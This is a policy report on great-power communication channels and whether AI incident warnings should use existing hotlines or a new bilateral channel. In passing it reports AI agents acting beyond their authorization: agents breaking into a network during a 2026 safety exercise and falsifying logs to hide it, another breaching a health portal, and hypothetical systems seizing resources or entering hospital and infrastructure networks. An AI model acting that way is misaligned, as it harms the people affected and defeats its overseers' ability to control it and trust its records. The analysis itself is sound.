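# Existing government channels and new bilateral channels for AI safety communication between great powers

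## What a government channel is and what AI safety messages it would carry

Rival governments keep standing arrangements for sending each other urgent messages. The best known is the hotline between Washington and Moscow, which dates from 1963, the year after the Cuban missile crisis. The United States and China announced a telephone link between their presidents in 1998. Other lines followed for missile launches, satellite collisions and computer intrusions, and in September 2026 the American and Chinese presidents agreed to add one for incidents involving artificial intelligence, alongside the talks that Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reported. ("Super intelligence", or SI, is the Trump administration's official term for AI.)

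A government can therefore send an AI warning through an existing channel or one built for AI. The two differ less in their technology than in who reads the message, what that person knows about AI, and which other disputes the two governments are discussing on the same channel.

### Terms

A channel is an agreed route by which named offices in two governments send each other messages, along with the people who staff it and the rules they follow. The short body of the *Memorandum of Understanding Regarding the Establishment of a Direct Communications Link* (1963), which created the Washington–Moscow line, requires each government to keep the link running on its own territory and deliver incoming messages promptly to its head of government. A longer annex covers the details, including who pays for each stretch of cable and who supplies spare parts. Moscow writes in Russian and Washington in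 English, and the receiving side translates.

A hotline is a channel that both sides keep open for urgent messages, by voice, text or video. The original one used teleprinters, not a red telephone, on a telegraph circuit that ran through London, Copenhagen, Stockholm and Helsinki, with a backup radio circuit through Tangier. Freeman and McFarland (2026) point out in *Seatbelts for Speeders* that text gave leaders time to read a message carefully before answering it.

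A dialogue is a series of scheduled meetings between officials. One example is the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement (MMCA) of 1998, under which the American and Chinese militaries meet to discuss safety at sea and in the air. A dialogue can settle what counts as an incident and who should call whom, but it cannot carry a warning between meetings. Godek and Elmgren's *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue* proposes such a dialogue for AI, which would produce common definitions and notification procedures. The two sides would also use it for routine exchange and to consult each other after an incident.

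An incident notification is a message telling the other government that a defined kind of event has happened or may be happening. In *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, written for the think tank IAPS, Elmgren and Koh define an AI incident as a discrete event in which an AI system malfunctions, falls into the wrong hands or behaves unexpectedly, and so endangers life or property badly enough to need an urgent, large-scale response. A gradual decline in a model's performance would not count. They avoid the word "reporting" because it suggests a duty to a regulator, whereas one state would notify another voluntarily. Diplomats class such notices as confidence-building measures, which are steps short of arms control that reduce fear and misreading.

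### From detection to reply

Suppose a company in country A has built an AI agent, a program that carries out long tasks online without step-by-step instructions. During one task, the agent enters a hospital network in country B without anyone in A having ordered it to, and part of the network goes down.

The case is invented, but it is close to real concerns and events. When asked what the United States and China would want to tell each other about, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution gave the broadcaster VOA nearly the same example, an accidental AI-driven attack that shuts down a hospital. Nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a safety exercise in 2026, and Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal.

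Neither government can send a message until someone notices the intrusion. In B, the hospital's technicians see strange accounts and screens that have stopped working. In A, the company may find the intrusion in the agent's logs, but it may miss it if the agent has falsified them. The agents in the Hugging Face case tried to conceal their activity this way. The first message is a warning if A notices first and a question if B does.

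Then a domestic body has to learn of the incident. Paul Triolo, a China technology specialist at the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, told VOA that both governments would first need systems requiring large AI companies to report serious incidents. Elmgren and Koh call the reporting systems on both sides underdeveloped, but they would start building the channel anyway because it takes time. Until those reporting systems work, A's government may learn of the hospital incident from B.

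Next an official decides whether to tell the other side. Triolo expects the two governments to agree on a threshold for this, but they would still need to determine who applies it. According to the Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, at least nine American agencies and offices contribute to governing advanced AI, and none is clearly responsible for evaluating models, let alone for risk diplomacy with Beijing. Responsibility is similarly unclear in China. In the hospital case, the official in A also has reasons to wait, because sending an early message means admitting that a domestic company has lost control of its product, and the message may turn out to be wrong.

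A channel can carry messages quickly if it has staff. In 1987 Washington and Moscow agreed to set up Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, permanently staffed offices that exchange arms-control notices. According to Gottemoeller and Zhukov's *Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers* (2023), staff at the American centre translate each incoming message and distribute it at once, and they test the line with human contact every two hours. According to Elmgren and Koh, a call on the Defense Telephone Link, nominally a hotline between the American and Chinese defence ministries, needs 48 hours' notice.

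A message can reach a government without reaching the officials who need it. In 1995 Norwegian scientists gave the Russian foreign ministry advance notice of a research rocket, but the notice never reached the defence ministry. Russia's early-warning system detected the launch, and President Boris Yeltsin and his commanders spent several minutes considering whether to activate their "nuclear briefcases". Gottemoeller and Zhukov say a channel has to ensure that someone answers and quickly passes the message to the responsible agencies. They think a notice sent through Moscow's risk reduction centre would have reached the right people. That is plausible, though nobody outside Russia seems to know why the original notice didn't reach the defence ministry.

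In an interview with Mishra (2024), in *China*, Tong Zhao of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace cited reports that a telecommunications directorate in Zhongnanhai, the leadership compound in Beijing, receives even defence messages first and then decides which military organisation should get them. If country B were China, the first person to read the hospital warning would probably be someone whose job is to forward messages.

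Whoever receives the message has to decide whether to believe it, because A would say the same thing after a real accident as it would to cover up an attack. The researcher Christopher LaRoche, quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, wrote that if AI agents got into sensitive American or Chinese infrastructure, it is unclear how either government would assure the other that no deliberate attack was under way. This uncertainty also makes it hard to limit the channel's scope. Elmgren and Koh would reserve the channel for shared risks such as malfunction, theft by third parties and loss of control, and would send clearly hostile acts by states elsewhere. But in the first hours B does not know which of these it is dealing with, and it relies partly on A's message to find out.

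The last kind of message is a reply, which could simply confirm that a message had arrived. Freeman and McFarland take up a suggestion from Christian Ruhl, a researcher on global catastrophic risk, for a text link that would let the receiving side do this without formally responding. Beijing has often left American calls unanswered, so even a confirmation would be an improvement.

### Four kinds of message

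The hospital message is a warning of an incident in progress and is useful for minutes or hours. The sender may be the government whose system has gone wrong, the government under attack, or a bystander. Ruhl (2024), in *The U.S. and China Need an AI Incidents Hotline*, imagines China learning that a civilian laboratory in a third country has trained a system that is accumulating resources on stock markets and trying to get into critical infrastructure. China would want to reach Washington, perhaps within minutes. In all these cases, the sender depends on a private company for most of the facts.

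Reassurance about a military system can be just as urgent, but it comes from a defence establishment and concerns equipment under its own command. In Ruhl's example, an American autonomous craft malfunctions or loses contact with its swarm in the South China Sea, and the American military wants its Chinese counterpart to know that the craft's behaviour is unintended. A precedent that did not involve AI dates from 11 September 2001, when American forces went to a higher state of alert while the military-to-military link in the Pentagon was down. Gottemoeller and Zhukov recount that Deputy Secretary of State Richard Armitage instead used the risk reduction centre to tell Moscow that the alert was "not directed at Russia".

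The sender of an advance notice chooses when to send it, days or weeks before a test or deployment. Ruhl suggests notices of major training runs (the computation that produces a new model) and of new military systems that use AI. Notices about military systems would be similar to existing practice with missiles. Notices about civilian training runs are harder because a government knows about a run only if the company tells it, and because the notice gives a competitor useful information.

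Routine exchange on testing methods has no deadline, so it belongs in a dialogue, and a hotline would add nothing to it. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November 2026 that he expected the US and China to exchange best practices for evaluating advanced models before release. According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he treated this as separate from the direct channel for serious incidents. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, want the exchange to stay modest, technical and free of negotiation, with delegations of senior officials and technical experts.

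The *Agreement on Measures to Reduce the Risk of Outbreak of Nuclear War* (U.S. Department of State, 1971) sorts messages in a similar way. Each side must tell the other immediately about an accidental or unexplained incident that might involve a nuclear detonation, and about unidentified objects on its missile-warning systems, if the event could create a risk of nuclear war. Each must also give advance notice of any missile launch that will leave its territory in the other's direction. In other unexplained nuclear incidents, each must act to reduce the chance that the other will misread its actions. Under Article 6, each side should use mainly the hotline for anything that needs "prompt clarification" and may use any means, including embassies, for the rest.

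Ruhl proposes an AI version of this agreement. The analogy is imperfect in one respect, because in 1971 the two governments owned every weapon they might have had to report on.

### The channels on record

The Washington–Moscow lines are well documented. The *Annex to the Agreement on Measures to Improve the Direct Communications Link* (1971) provided for satellite circuits on the hotline, and the *Agreement to Expand the U.S.-USSR Direct Communications Link* (1984) added facsimile machines so that leaders could send maps and charts. The main source on the risk reduction centres is the Bureau of Arms Control, Verification and Compliance's *Agreement on the Establishment of Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers* (1987), and the main source on three cyber arrangements is the White House's *U.S.-Russian Cooperation on Information and Communications Technology Security* (2013). Most of the entries below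 on lines with China follow Freeman and McFarland, and the space line comes from Zhao's interview with Mishra. The table omits lines that the American and Russian militaries opened for a single theatre of war, such as Syria.

| Year | Offices connected | Medium | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1963 | American and Soviet (now Russian) heads of government | Teletype, later satellite and facsimile | Emergencies |
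| 1987 | US State Department and Soviet (now Russian) defence ministry, through the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers | Facsimile by satellite, later scanned files | Arms-control and other notifications |
| 1998 (January) | US and Chinese militaries, under the MMCA | Scheduled meetings | Safety at sea and in the air |
| 1998 (April) | US and Chinese presidents | Secure telephone | Rapid contact between leaders |
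| 2008 | US and Chinese defence ministries, on the Defense Telephone Link | Telephone; video from 2015 | Crisis management and confidence building |
| 2013 | US Computer Emergency Readiness Team and its Russian counterpart | Technical data exchange | Signs of malware and other threats |
| 2013 | The two Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers | Their existing link | Formal inquiries about cyber incidents |
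| 2013 | US Cybersecurity Coordinator and deputy secretary of Russia's Security Council | Secure voice line within the hotline | Crises that arise from a cyber incident |
| 2014 | US and Chinese militaries | Notices, with the Defense Telephone Link as one route | Major military activities; rules of behaviour |
| 2016 | US and Chinese governments | Hotline | Cybercrime and related issues |
| 2020 | US and Chinese governments | Working group | Crisis communications |
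| By 2024 | US Joint Space Operations Center and its Chinese counterparts | Direct warnings | Imminent satellite collisions |
| 2025 | US and Chinese militaries | Pledge to set up channels | Preventing clashes and escalation |
| 2026 | US and Chinese governments | Direct channel, details still open | AI incidents |

The Russian lines tend to connect staffed desks. *INSS visits National and Nuclear Risk Reduction Center* (Gamberini, 2024) records that the American risk reduction centre was still exchanging notices round the clock at the end of 2024, including notices on cyber incidents. The Chinese lines mostly connect leaders and militaries. The space line is an exception, because it lets an American operations centre warn its Chinese counterparts directly, without going through the foreign ministry or an embassy. Before 2026 no line in the table joined the bodies that test AI models.

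### From reuse to creation

The smallest step a government can take is to use an existing channel without changing it. A protocol to the 1987 agreement lets either side send types of messages that the agreement does not list, at its own discretion and as a gesture of good will. If countries A and B were the United States and Russia, A could already send the hospital warning this way. But there would be no agreed format for it, and the officer on duty in B might have no instructions about who should see it.

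Amending a channel's rules addresses that. The 1987 agreement allows the parties to change the list of notifications as they reach new agreements, and in 2013 the two governments decided to put cyber inquiries on the same link. Ruhl offers a similar amendment as an alternative to a new line: an explicit agreement to discuss AI incidents on existing hotlines. Godek and Elmgren's plan to adapt the MMCA and the Defense Telephone Link to military AI would also be an amendment. Using a channel unchanged and amending it both count as reuse.

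A branch uses an existing channel's equipment but has its own officials for the new subject. One example is the 2013 voice line between the American cybersecurity coordinator and the Russian deputy secretary, which is part of the leaders' hotline but connects two officials who deal with cyber incidents. A branch saves building a second system, but anything that affects the main line may also affect the branch.

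At the far end of this range, governments create a channel only for AI. They have to negotiate its offices, formats, hours and encryption from scratch, but they can choose people who understand the subject. Governments can also combine options from across the range. The 2013 cyber package included a new link between computer emergency teams for routine data, an amended use of the risk reduction centres for inquiries, and a branch of the hotline for crises.

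### Credibility, speed and capture

Three tests determine how good an arrangement is. The first is credibility, or whether the receiving government has grounds to believe the message. B's officials will want evidence beyond A's word that the agent acted without orders, and they need someone who can understand that evidence. Elmgren and Koh fault the existing US–China lines on this point because the people on them lack the expertise to judge what an AI incident means, and the two governments have no shared definitions or procedures.

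Speed is the time from detection to a useful reply, and transmission takes up little of it. If A's ministries argue for six hours over who may send the warning, a faster line will not help the hospital. A faster channel can also be less credible. Two technicians may be able to talk within minutes, but B's leaders may put more trust in a message from A's president, who will take longer to brief.

The remaining test is resistance to capture by other disputes, which means the channel keeps carrying AI messages while the two governments fight about Taiwan, tariffs or chips. One government may suspend contact as a protest, or practise issue linkage, making cooperation on one subject depend on concessions in another. Kimmel, in *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety*, writes that unrelated issues have derailed some earlier US–China efforts and that others turned into airings of grievances. Elmgren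 and Koh think the strongest safeguard is for both governments to be about equally afraid, because if both expect to benefit from the channel, neither gains by using it as leverage. That reasoning applies better to setting up a channel than to using it during an incident. While the hospital is down, B needs to know what the agent is and how to stop it, and A, which has the answer, may be tempted to demand a concession for it.

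## Adding AI to a channel that already exists

Governments that face a new problem tend to try the arrangements they already have. In *Institutional Choice and Global Commerce*, Jupille, Mattli and Snidal describe four strategies: use, select, change and create. If one institution obviously fits, governments use it, as they would use the World Health Organization for an unknown virus. If several might fit, they select one. A North American trade dispute, for example, could go to the World Trade Organization or to the regional trade agreement. If none fits well enough, they change an existing institution's basic rules, for example by revising its treaty. Small adjustments that officials make along the way still count as use. Governments create a new institution only as a last resort.

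The order follows from Jupille and colleagues' assumption that officials see only a few options and settle for the first one that is good enough. They consider the next only when the current arrangement falls below some minimum. In standard theories of institutional design, by contrast, governments compare every option and work back from the outcome they want. If officials do settle for good enough, creation should be rare and slow, and should happen mostly after a breakdown or a major crisis. One of the book's cases is the Mixed Courts of Egypt, the first international tribunals for commercial disputes. Merchants were calling for such a system by the middle of the nineteenth century, but the courts did not open until 1876.

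Jupille and colleagues developed the theory for global commerce, though they expect it to apply more widely. Trade disputes are frequent, so governments soon find out whether a tribunal works. But a crisis hotline may sit idle for years, and officials may learn only during an emergency that it is below the minimum. So the fact that two governments still keep an old hotline is weak evidence that it would work for AI.

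### Nuclear accidents on the hotline

The 1963 hotline was for emergencies in general. The 1971 agreement on reducing the risk of nuclear war, usually called the Accidents Measures Agreement, gave it the specific job of carrying the urgent notices that each government now had to send the other about certain nuclear events. The terminals, staff and working languages stayed the same. The satellite circuits agreed in 1971 were still not officially in operation at the start of 1977.

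That detail comes from the Department of Defense's *Communications Between the US and USSR in Time of Crisis* (1977), a declassified paper for the White House that describes the existing procedure applied to accident notices. The main American terminal was in the Pentagon's command centre, whose staff tested the line and translated messages. The president had to approve every outgoing message, either directly or through the secretary of state, the secretary of defense or the national security adviser. The duty officer then had to confirm with the White House that the text was authentic. Even so, an urgent message of two or three sentences could reach Moscow within five minutes, and translating an incoming one took about ten.

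In 1976 the two governments added a protocol to make this even faster. It lists six situations and gives each a short message, made up of the code word ATOM and a number. Both sides keep the full text for each number, so the sender transmits only the code and follows up with details.

| Message | Situation | What the receiver must do |
|---|---|---|
| ATOM 111 | An accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident may involve a nuclear detonation | Send whatever information it thinks necessary |
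| ATOM 222 | The sender's missile-warning systems have detected unidentified objects | Send information urgently |
| ATOM 333 | The sender has detected interference with its warning systems or their communications | Send information urgently |
| ATOM 444 | A missile without a nuclear weapon has gone astray, or may do so, beyond the sender's territory | Send whatever information it thinks necessary |
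| ATOM 555 | After an unexplained nuclear incident, the sender might misread the receiver's actions | Send information urgently |
| ATOM 666 | After an unexplained nuclear incident, the receiver might misread the sender's actions | Send whatever information it thinks necessary |

The protocol saves transmission time. It also settles in advance which messages are questions and obliges the other side to answer them urgently with what it knows. The negotiators needed five years after the main agreement to agree on these terms, and the protocol took effect only in March 1977.

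It is hard to know whether anyone has ever sent one of these notices. According to the Department of Defense, former presidents had released nothing about their use of the line except the exchanges during the 1967 Arab–Israeli war, and both sides had used it infrequently since then. Officials had enough experience with the line to expect that a message would get the Soviet leader's immediate attention.

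### Cyber incidents through the risk reduction centres

The Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers had long been taking on new work before anyone asked them to carry cyber messages. When the American centre opened on 1 April 1988, its only link was to the Soviet defence ministry. According to the State Department's *United States Nuclear Risk Reduction Center (NRRC)*, it later exchanged information with more than 55 foreign governments. *Obama used a cybersecurity link for the first time to warn Russia* (2016), a post on a specialist blog about government communications, reports that encrypted e-mail replaced the fax machines and their encryption keys on floppy disks in late 1995. The operators also have a chat channel for coordinating with each other.

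In November 2011, Vice President Joe Biden said that Washington was working with Moscow to link the two countries' computer emergency teams and their risk reduction centres (The Moscow Times, 2011). The presidents announced the result about nineteen months later, in June 2013, although the change used existing offices and an existing link.

The 2013 decision covered inquiries about cyber incidents "of national concern". According to the White House, the centres' existing staff would handle these along with the messages they already handled. Neither centre specialised in computer security, which the two governments left to a separate exchange between their computer emergency teams.

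The best-documented use came in the autumn of 2016, when the Obama administration wanted Russia to stop interfering in the American election. President Obama spoke to President Putin in person in September. On 7 October Susan Rice, the national security adviser, gave the Russian ambassador a written warning of economic consequences. About a week later the ambassador brought a reply that Rice described to the Senate Intelligence Committee as "denial and obfuscation". On 31 October the administration sent a message over the risk reduction link. According to an official who spoke to NBC News, part of it read, "International law, including the law for armed conflict, applies to actions in cyberspace."

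The Senate committee knew of eight messages in this exchange, four from each side, and found substantive information in only three. The Americans followed their first message with technical details of the hacking. Russia denied any connection and said it had been a victim of some of the same activity.

Accounts differ on why the administration picked this link. The blogger thinks it was a compromise, because each word counted, which favoured writing, but the leaders' hotline probably seemed too dramatic. The blogger also thinks a call between foreign ministers would have suited a warning better, since the cyber arrangement was for technical information about intrusions that might look like deliberate attacks. *The U.S. Response to Russian Pre-Election Meddling* (McClure, 2016) quotes a senior official as saying that "the fact that we used this channel was part of the messaging". Rice told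 the senators that she did not regard the choice as an escalation. Russian officials had often complained that Washington was not using standard, official channels, and using this one addressed that complaint.

It is hard to tell whether the message had any effect. CyberScoop reported that James Clapper, the director of national intelligence, told a House committee that the activity against election systems "seemed to have curtailed". By then Moscow had also received private warnings and a public accusation, so nobody can attribute any decline to the link in particular.

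The episode shows that the extended link could deliver a message and bring back an answer. But the message was an accusation, and Russia had good reason to deny it. The link was designed for an intrusion that neither government ordered and that both want to understand. An AI accident would be more like that, and there is no public record of the link being tested in such a case. American officials also gave parts of the message to the press within weeks. A government that expects such leaks will be slower to use the link to admit that one of its companies has lost control of an AI agent.

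### The centres after New START

New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic nuclear weapons, accounted for much of the centres' routine traffic. Putin suspended Russia's participation in February 2023. The Arms Control Association reported that on 29 March, Deputy Foreign Minister Sergei Ryabkov said all notifications and data exchange under the treaty had stopped. He seemed to include warnings of missile tests, but corrected himself a day later. AP's *Russia to keep missile test notices under Cold War-era deal* (2023) reported that Russia would continue those warnings under a separate US–Soviet agreement of 1988. NTI's *Risky Business* also recorded Moscow's promise to keep sending launch notices, and its complaint that treaty inspections could help Ukraine attack Russian bases.

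So the centres lost part of their traffic but stayed open. Gottemoeller and Zhukov, writing that October, credit the habit of routine messaging with keeping a channel open while other contacts became sparse. The American centre was still exchanging notices around the clock at the end of 2024. The Washington Examiner's *US and Russia agree to restart military communications* reports that the two governments agreed to do so when New START expired in February 2026, which implies that other lines had lapsed.

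The launch notices survived Russia's suspension of the larger treaty, which did not affect their separate 1988 agreement. If negotiators attached AI notices to a broad arms-control treaty, a dispute about warheads could stop the notices.

The United States has tried to extend this kind of practice to China. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Risk Reduction*, it proposed launch notification and nuclear crisis communication among the five recognised nuclear powers, which include Russia and China. The State Department said in May 2026 that there was not yet consensus on the proposals.

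### Military notices between the United States and China

The closest American arrangement with China is a non-binding 2014 memorandum on notifying each other of major military activities. Freeman and McFarland recount that the two governments concluded it, along with a memorandum on rules of behaviour, when relations were poor. The United States had indicted Chinese hackers with alleged ties to the military, and China had pulled out of a joint working group on cybersecurity. The governments named the Defense Telephone Link as one way to pass on information under the notification memorandum.

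The memorandum thus added a subject to an existing line without changing the line's offices or users. Freeman and McFarland give no example of a notice that the two militaries sent under the memorandum, though some may have been sent privately. They report one success for the link, in the autumn of 2020, when General Mark Milley reassured his Chinese counterpart that President Trump would not start a crisis before the election. That reassurance was improvised and had little to do with the memorandum, which concerned planned activities. On other occasions China has refused calls on the link.

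The sender of a voluntary notice also decides when to give it. In July 2026 China told Australia, Japan, New Zealand and Papua New Guinea about a submarine-launched missile test only several hours beforehand. More than 40 countries, led by the United States, then called for at least 24 hours' notice, and China rejected the call, according to Eurasia Review's *More Than 40 Countries Urge 24-Hour Notice Before Ballistic Missile Tests* (2026). If Beijing gives similarly short notice of major AI training runs or new military systems, Washington may not have time to ask a useful question.

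### An AI version of the 1971 agreement

Ruhl made his proposal in June 2024, shortly after American and Chinese officials met in Geneva for their first government talks on AI. He worried that such talks would produce only discussion unless diplomats soon had measures to agree on. His proposal combines two Cold War steps, a direct communication line and a rule about when to use it. The two governments would sign an AI Incidents Measures Agreement and commit to telling each other about accidents involving civilian or military AI systems. They could send these messages over a new AI hotline, the presidential telephone or the Defense Telephone Link.

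Ruhl argues that the two sides could agree on this without first addressing sensitive subjects such as American export controls on advanced chips. He also sees some support for the general approach in both countries. The US National Security Commission on AI suggested an agreement on incidents involving autonomous systems, modeled on the 1972 US–Soviet agreement on naval incidents. Zhou Bo, a senior colonel in the Chinese military, has praised the 1972 agreement as a guide for managing competition between the US and China. Ruhl discloses that a fund he manages paid for a think-tank study that developed the commission's idea.

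The proposal's main strength is that it covers when to use the channel as well as the channel itself. Governments that already have a hotline may still disagree about whether an event calls for using it, and a written duty to notify would narrow that disagreement. But the 1971 agreement had a fairly clear trigger, an event that could create a risk of nuclear war, and AI has no settled equivalent. Part of Ruhl's plan has also lost its parallel in US law. He compared notices of training runs to companies' duty to inform the US government under a 2023 executive order, which President Trump revoked in January 2025.

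Ruhl wants any measures to stay useful as models become more capable, which is difficult with a fixed list of codes like the one from 1976. But a standing US–Soviet commission could amend the protocol without reopening the 1971 agreement, and an AI list could work the same way. It might begin with one code meaning "an AI system from our territory is acting in your networks without authorisation" and another meaning "we have found such a system and think it came from you". The second, like ATOM 222, would oblige the receiver to send what it knows urgently. Officials could add codes as they learned what kinds of incident happen.

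### Technical contacts as carriers

Diplomats and soldiers staff most of the lines above, but a government could also send AI messages through technical incident responders, such as the American and Russian computer emergency response teams in the 2013 package. The first evidence of many AI incidents would be the kind these teams already handle, such as a strange account, an unexpected program or a connection to an unfamiliar server. A technician can act on that evidence before anyone has determined what caused it.

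It is unclear how much information the American and Russian teams exchanged. Press reports in 2016 said that the Obama administration had never used the "cyber line" before. As the blogger points out, this could mean just that the president had never sent a message that way, or that the teams had shared no information on suspicious intrusions since 2013.

Another option is to use the bodies that evaluate AI models. Paul Triolo told VOA that an incident channel would probably need dedicated technical staff, who could work in existing AI safety institutions or in new regulatory bodies. The obvious American home is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department office that tests advanced models. China's nearest counterpart, the China AI Safety and Development Association, began in 2025 as a network of institutes, so it is less clear that anyone there could receive a warning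 on the government's behalf. People in such bodies could judge whether a described failure is plausible, which staff at an emergency response team might not be able to do. The emergency team would know how to get an intruder out of a network, and a hospital would need both kinds of expertise.

Technical contacts are weaker when a message needs authority. An engineer can report what an AI agent did but cannot promise that the government behind it will not attack. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution told VOA that an incident affecting nuclear command systems or similarly critical infrastructure should quickly reach both leaders. Technicians would therefore need a rule for passing such cases up. Technical contacts face a further obstacle in China, where, according to Freeman and McFarland, lower-level officials who deal directly with a foreign government risk accusations of foreign influence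 and tend to wait until the top leadership has settled on a response.

The evidence may also be sensitive. Triolo thinks how long an AI channel lasts depends on how well it protects sensitive information. The logs that would help B remove the agent could show how A's company builds its models or which security holes the agent can exploit. A's technicians might need clearance from lawyers or intelligence officials before sending the logs, which would take up some of the time that direct contact was supposed to save.

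### What the old channels lack

Elmgren and Koh see a lack of expertise on the US–China lines, and the American risk reduction centre probably has the same problem. Its Foreign Service officers, civil servants and technical support staff can forward a notice about a rogue agent, but they are unlikely to know whether the sender's explanation makes sense. This mattered less for nuclear notices, because the defence ministry that received them already employed people who understood missiles. Much of the expertise on AI is in private companies.

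Message formats do not carry over either. A missile notice has obvious contents, such as the time and direction of a launch. For an AI incident, B would want to know which system was involved, what access it had gained, whether copies were still running and how to shut it down. None of the arrangements above has a form with those fields. The 2013 decision let the two sides make inquiries about cyber incidents, but the White House fact sheet does not define an incident or specify what an inquiry should contain.

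The other gap is in getting messages to the right people. Norway gave early and accurate notice of its 1995 rocket launch, but the notice apparently never reached the Russian radar crews. Gottemoeller and Zhukov prefer to send messages through the risk reduction centres, which makes sense for a rocket because the Russian centre is inside the defence ministry. That location could be a drawback for AI, because an agent in a hospital network is primarily a problem for the hospital and the civilian computer specialists who help it. A message that arrives at a military desk may also look more threatening than its sender intended.

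If country A, where the company built the agent, is the United States and country B is Russia, the centres could transmit the warning at any hour. The officer on duty in Moscow would see a report of a foreign AI system inside a Russian hospital, with no agreed code marking it as an accident. Someone would then have to find the hospital's technicians and put them in touch with the American company. The existing channel would cover the first few minutes of the response, but the two governments have made no arrangements for the rest.

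If B is China, A has fewer existing channels to reuse. The presidential telephone needs two leaders who are ready to talk, and the Defense Telephone Link would bring in the military, after a delay. The 2016 cybercrime hotline is closest in subject, but it is unclear whether its staff would consider an accident with no criminal behind it part of their job. An American official in a hurry might call the Chinese embassy, which would probably pass the message to the foreign ministry in Beijing, the same kind of office where the Norwegian notice got stuck.

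## Creating a channel for AI alone

Governments have built new channels several times because existing ones had failed or did not cover the problem. The records of those projects show roughly how long an AI channel might take to build and what its designers would have to decide.

### How earlier channels came about

During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, Washington and Moscow depended on telegrams. *In Case of Emergency* (Maranzani, 2013) reports that one 3,000-word message from the Soviet premier, Nikita Khrushchev, took more than 12 hours to process. Soviet diplomats in Washington had to hand their telegrams to a messenger. Ruhl quotes their ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, recalling that the embassy "could only pray" the messenger would go straight to the Western Union office and not stop to chat with a girl.

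Both governments had proposed better communications before the crisis. According to *Hot Line Agreements*, a history on the Federation of American Scientists website, an American draft treaty of April 1962 called for rapid communications between heads of government, and the Soviet Union added a similar idea to its own draft in July. Both drafts were plans for general disarmament, however, and Moscow would not separate this part from the rest. In December, a US working paper proposed a communications link that the two sides could adopt by itself. Negotiators signed the agreement in June 1963, and the line opened on 30 August, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *There Never Was Such a Thing as a Red Phone*, less than nine months after the working paper. The crisis obviously sped up the process, but it probably also helped that the link no longer depended on a disarmament treaty.

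Amending an existing channel is not always faster than creating a new one. Improving the hotline between the United States and the Soviet Union took longer than building it. The two governments agreed in September 1971 to add satellite circuits, which were working in January 1978. In May 1983, President Reagan proposed adding fax machines, which came into use in 1986.

The Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972, which dealt with dangerous encounters between American and Soviet ships and aircraft, also took years. The United States proposed talks in March 1968, and the Soviet Union did not accept until November 1970, according to FAS. The talks themselves took only two sessions of nine days each, according to Smith in *Incidents‐At‐Sea Treaty, U.S.–Soviet*, who attributes the speed to naval staffs discussing practical matters away from political attention. The agreement was ready for the Moscow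 summit of May 1972, but the big arms treaties overshadowed it there, as the U.S. Naval Institute's *Revisit Incidents at Sea* notes.

Under the agreement, each side normally gives three to five days' notice of any planned action that could endanger ships or aircraft. Naval attachés, who represent their navy at an embassy, pass on information about incidents. The two sides also meet every year to review how the agreement is working. FAS traces a 1973 protocol, which bans simulated attacks on each other's nonmilitary ships, to the first meeting of the agreement's consultative committee, so the people who used the agreement had found and closed a gap in it within a year.

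In April 1980, a few months after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, the United States accused Soviet ships and aircraft of breaking the rules of the Incidents at Sea agreement (INCSEA) six times in eight days around the USS *Harlan County*, which was observing an exercise in the Barents Sea. Navy officials protested to the Soviet naval attaché in Washington, as the agreement provides. After two more incidents, the head of the US Navy considered postponing that year's review, according to the Naval Historical Foundation's *We Are Not Hearing About Any Fiftieth Anniversary INCSEA Celebrations* (2022). The reviews continued after the Soviet Union dissolved, and the American and Russian navies held one in Moscow as late as July 2018, according to the U.S. Navy's *INCSEA 2018 Statement* (2018).

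American officials proposed the Defense Telephone Link to the Chinese military in the early 2000s, and the two sides agreed on it in February 2008. Freeman and McFarland point out that relations were bad during the final year of negotiation. China tested an antisatellite weapon and later refused to let US warships into Hong Kong ahead of a storm. The tension evidently did not stop the deal, though it may have slowed it.

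The two governments have a space link for collision warnings that bypasses diplomats, but it is unclear when they set it up or how long they negotiated. In his interview with Mishra, Zhao mentions proposals for similar direct lines between foreign commanders and China's theatre commands, each of which runs military operations in one region. Collision warnings are an easy subject for a direct link because both countries can track satellites, so the receiver can check a warning against its own data, and because debris from a collision would threaten both countries' spacecraft. An AI warning would usually be harder to check.

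### The cybercrime hotline

The closest precedent in subject matter is the US–China cybercrime hotline. Presidents Obama and Xi committed to it in September 2015, along with a pledge not to steal trade secrets for commercial advantage. Attorney General Loretta Lynch and Homeland Security Secretary Jeh Johnson said in *Joint Statement* that the hotline would handle urgent issues "that have not otherwise been successfully resolved". It was meant to escalate stalled requests to senior officials, rather than to raise an alarm in the first minutes of an incident.

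The presidents had left the details for later. In December 2015 the two sides decided to work out the hotline's scope, goals and procedures before their next meeting, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *First U.S.-China High-Level Joint Dialogue on Cybercrime and Related Issues* (2015). They ran a tabletop exercise in April 2016. In June, the Department of Justice reported, they agreed on the procedures and planned to test the line before September. Progress looked modest from outside. Dark Reading's *US, China Agree To Set Up A Cyber Hotline*, which summarises a Wall Street Journal report on the June meeting, lists the creation of temporary email addresses as a key achievement. But in August, about eleven months after the summit, China's Ministry of Public Security reported that its line to the Department of Homeland Security was running, according to Segal's *The U.S.-China Cyber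 Espionage Deal One Year Later*.

In October 2017, under President Trump, the two governments said they intended to "make full use of" the hotline for urgent problems in significant cybersecurity incidents, according to the U.S. Department of Justice. That wording covers more than cybercrime and might include a runaway AI agent with no criminal behind it.

Neither government has given outsiders much reason to think the hotline was used. Freeman and McFarland list it but give no example of a call. In July 2018, Mitchell (2018) reported in Inside Cybersecurity that the US Trade Representative had accused China of breaking its 2015 promise on trade secrets, yet the United States had not publicly used any of the agreement's own tools to make that accusation. Officials may still have used the hotline privately for ordinary cases.

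| Channel | Proposal or first commitment | Agreement | In operation |
|---|---|---|---|
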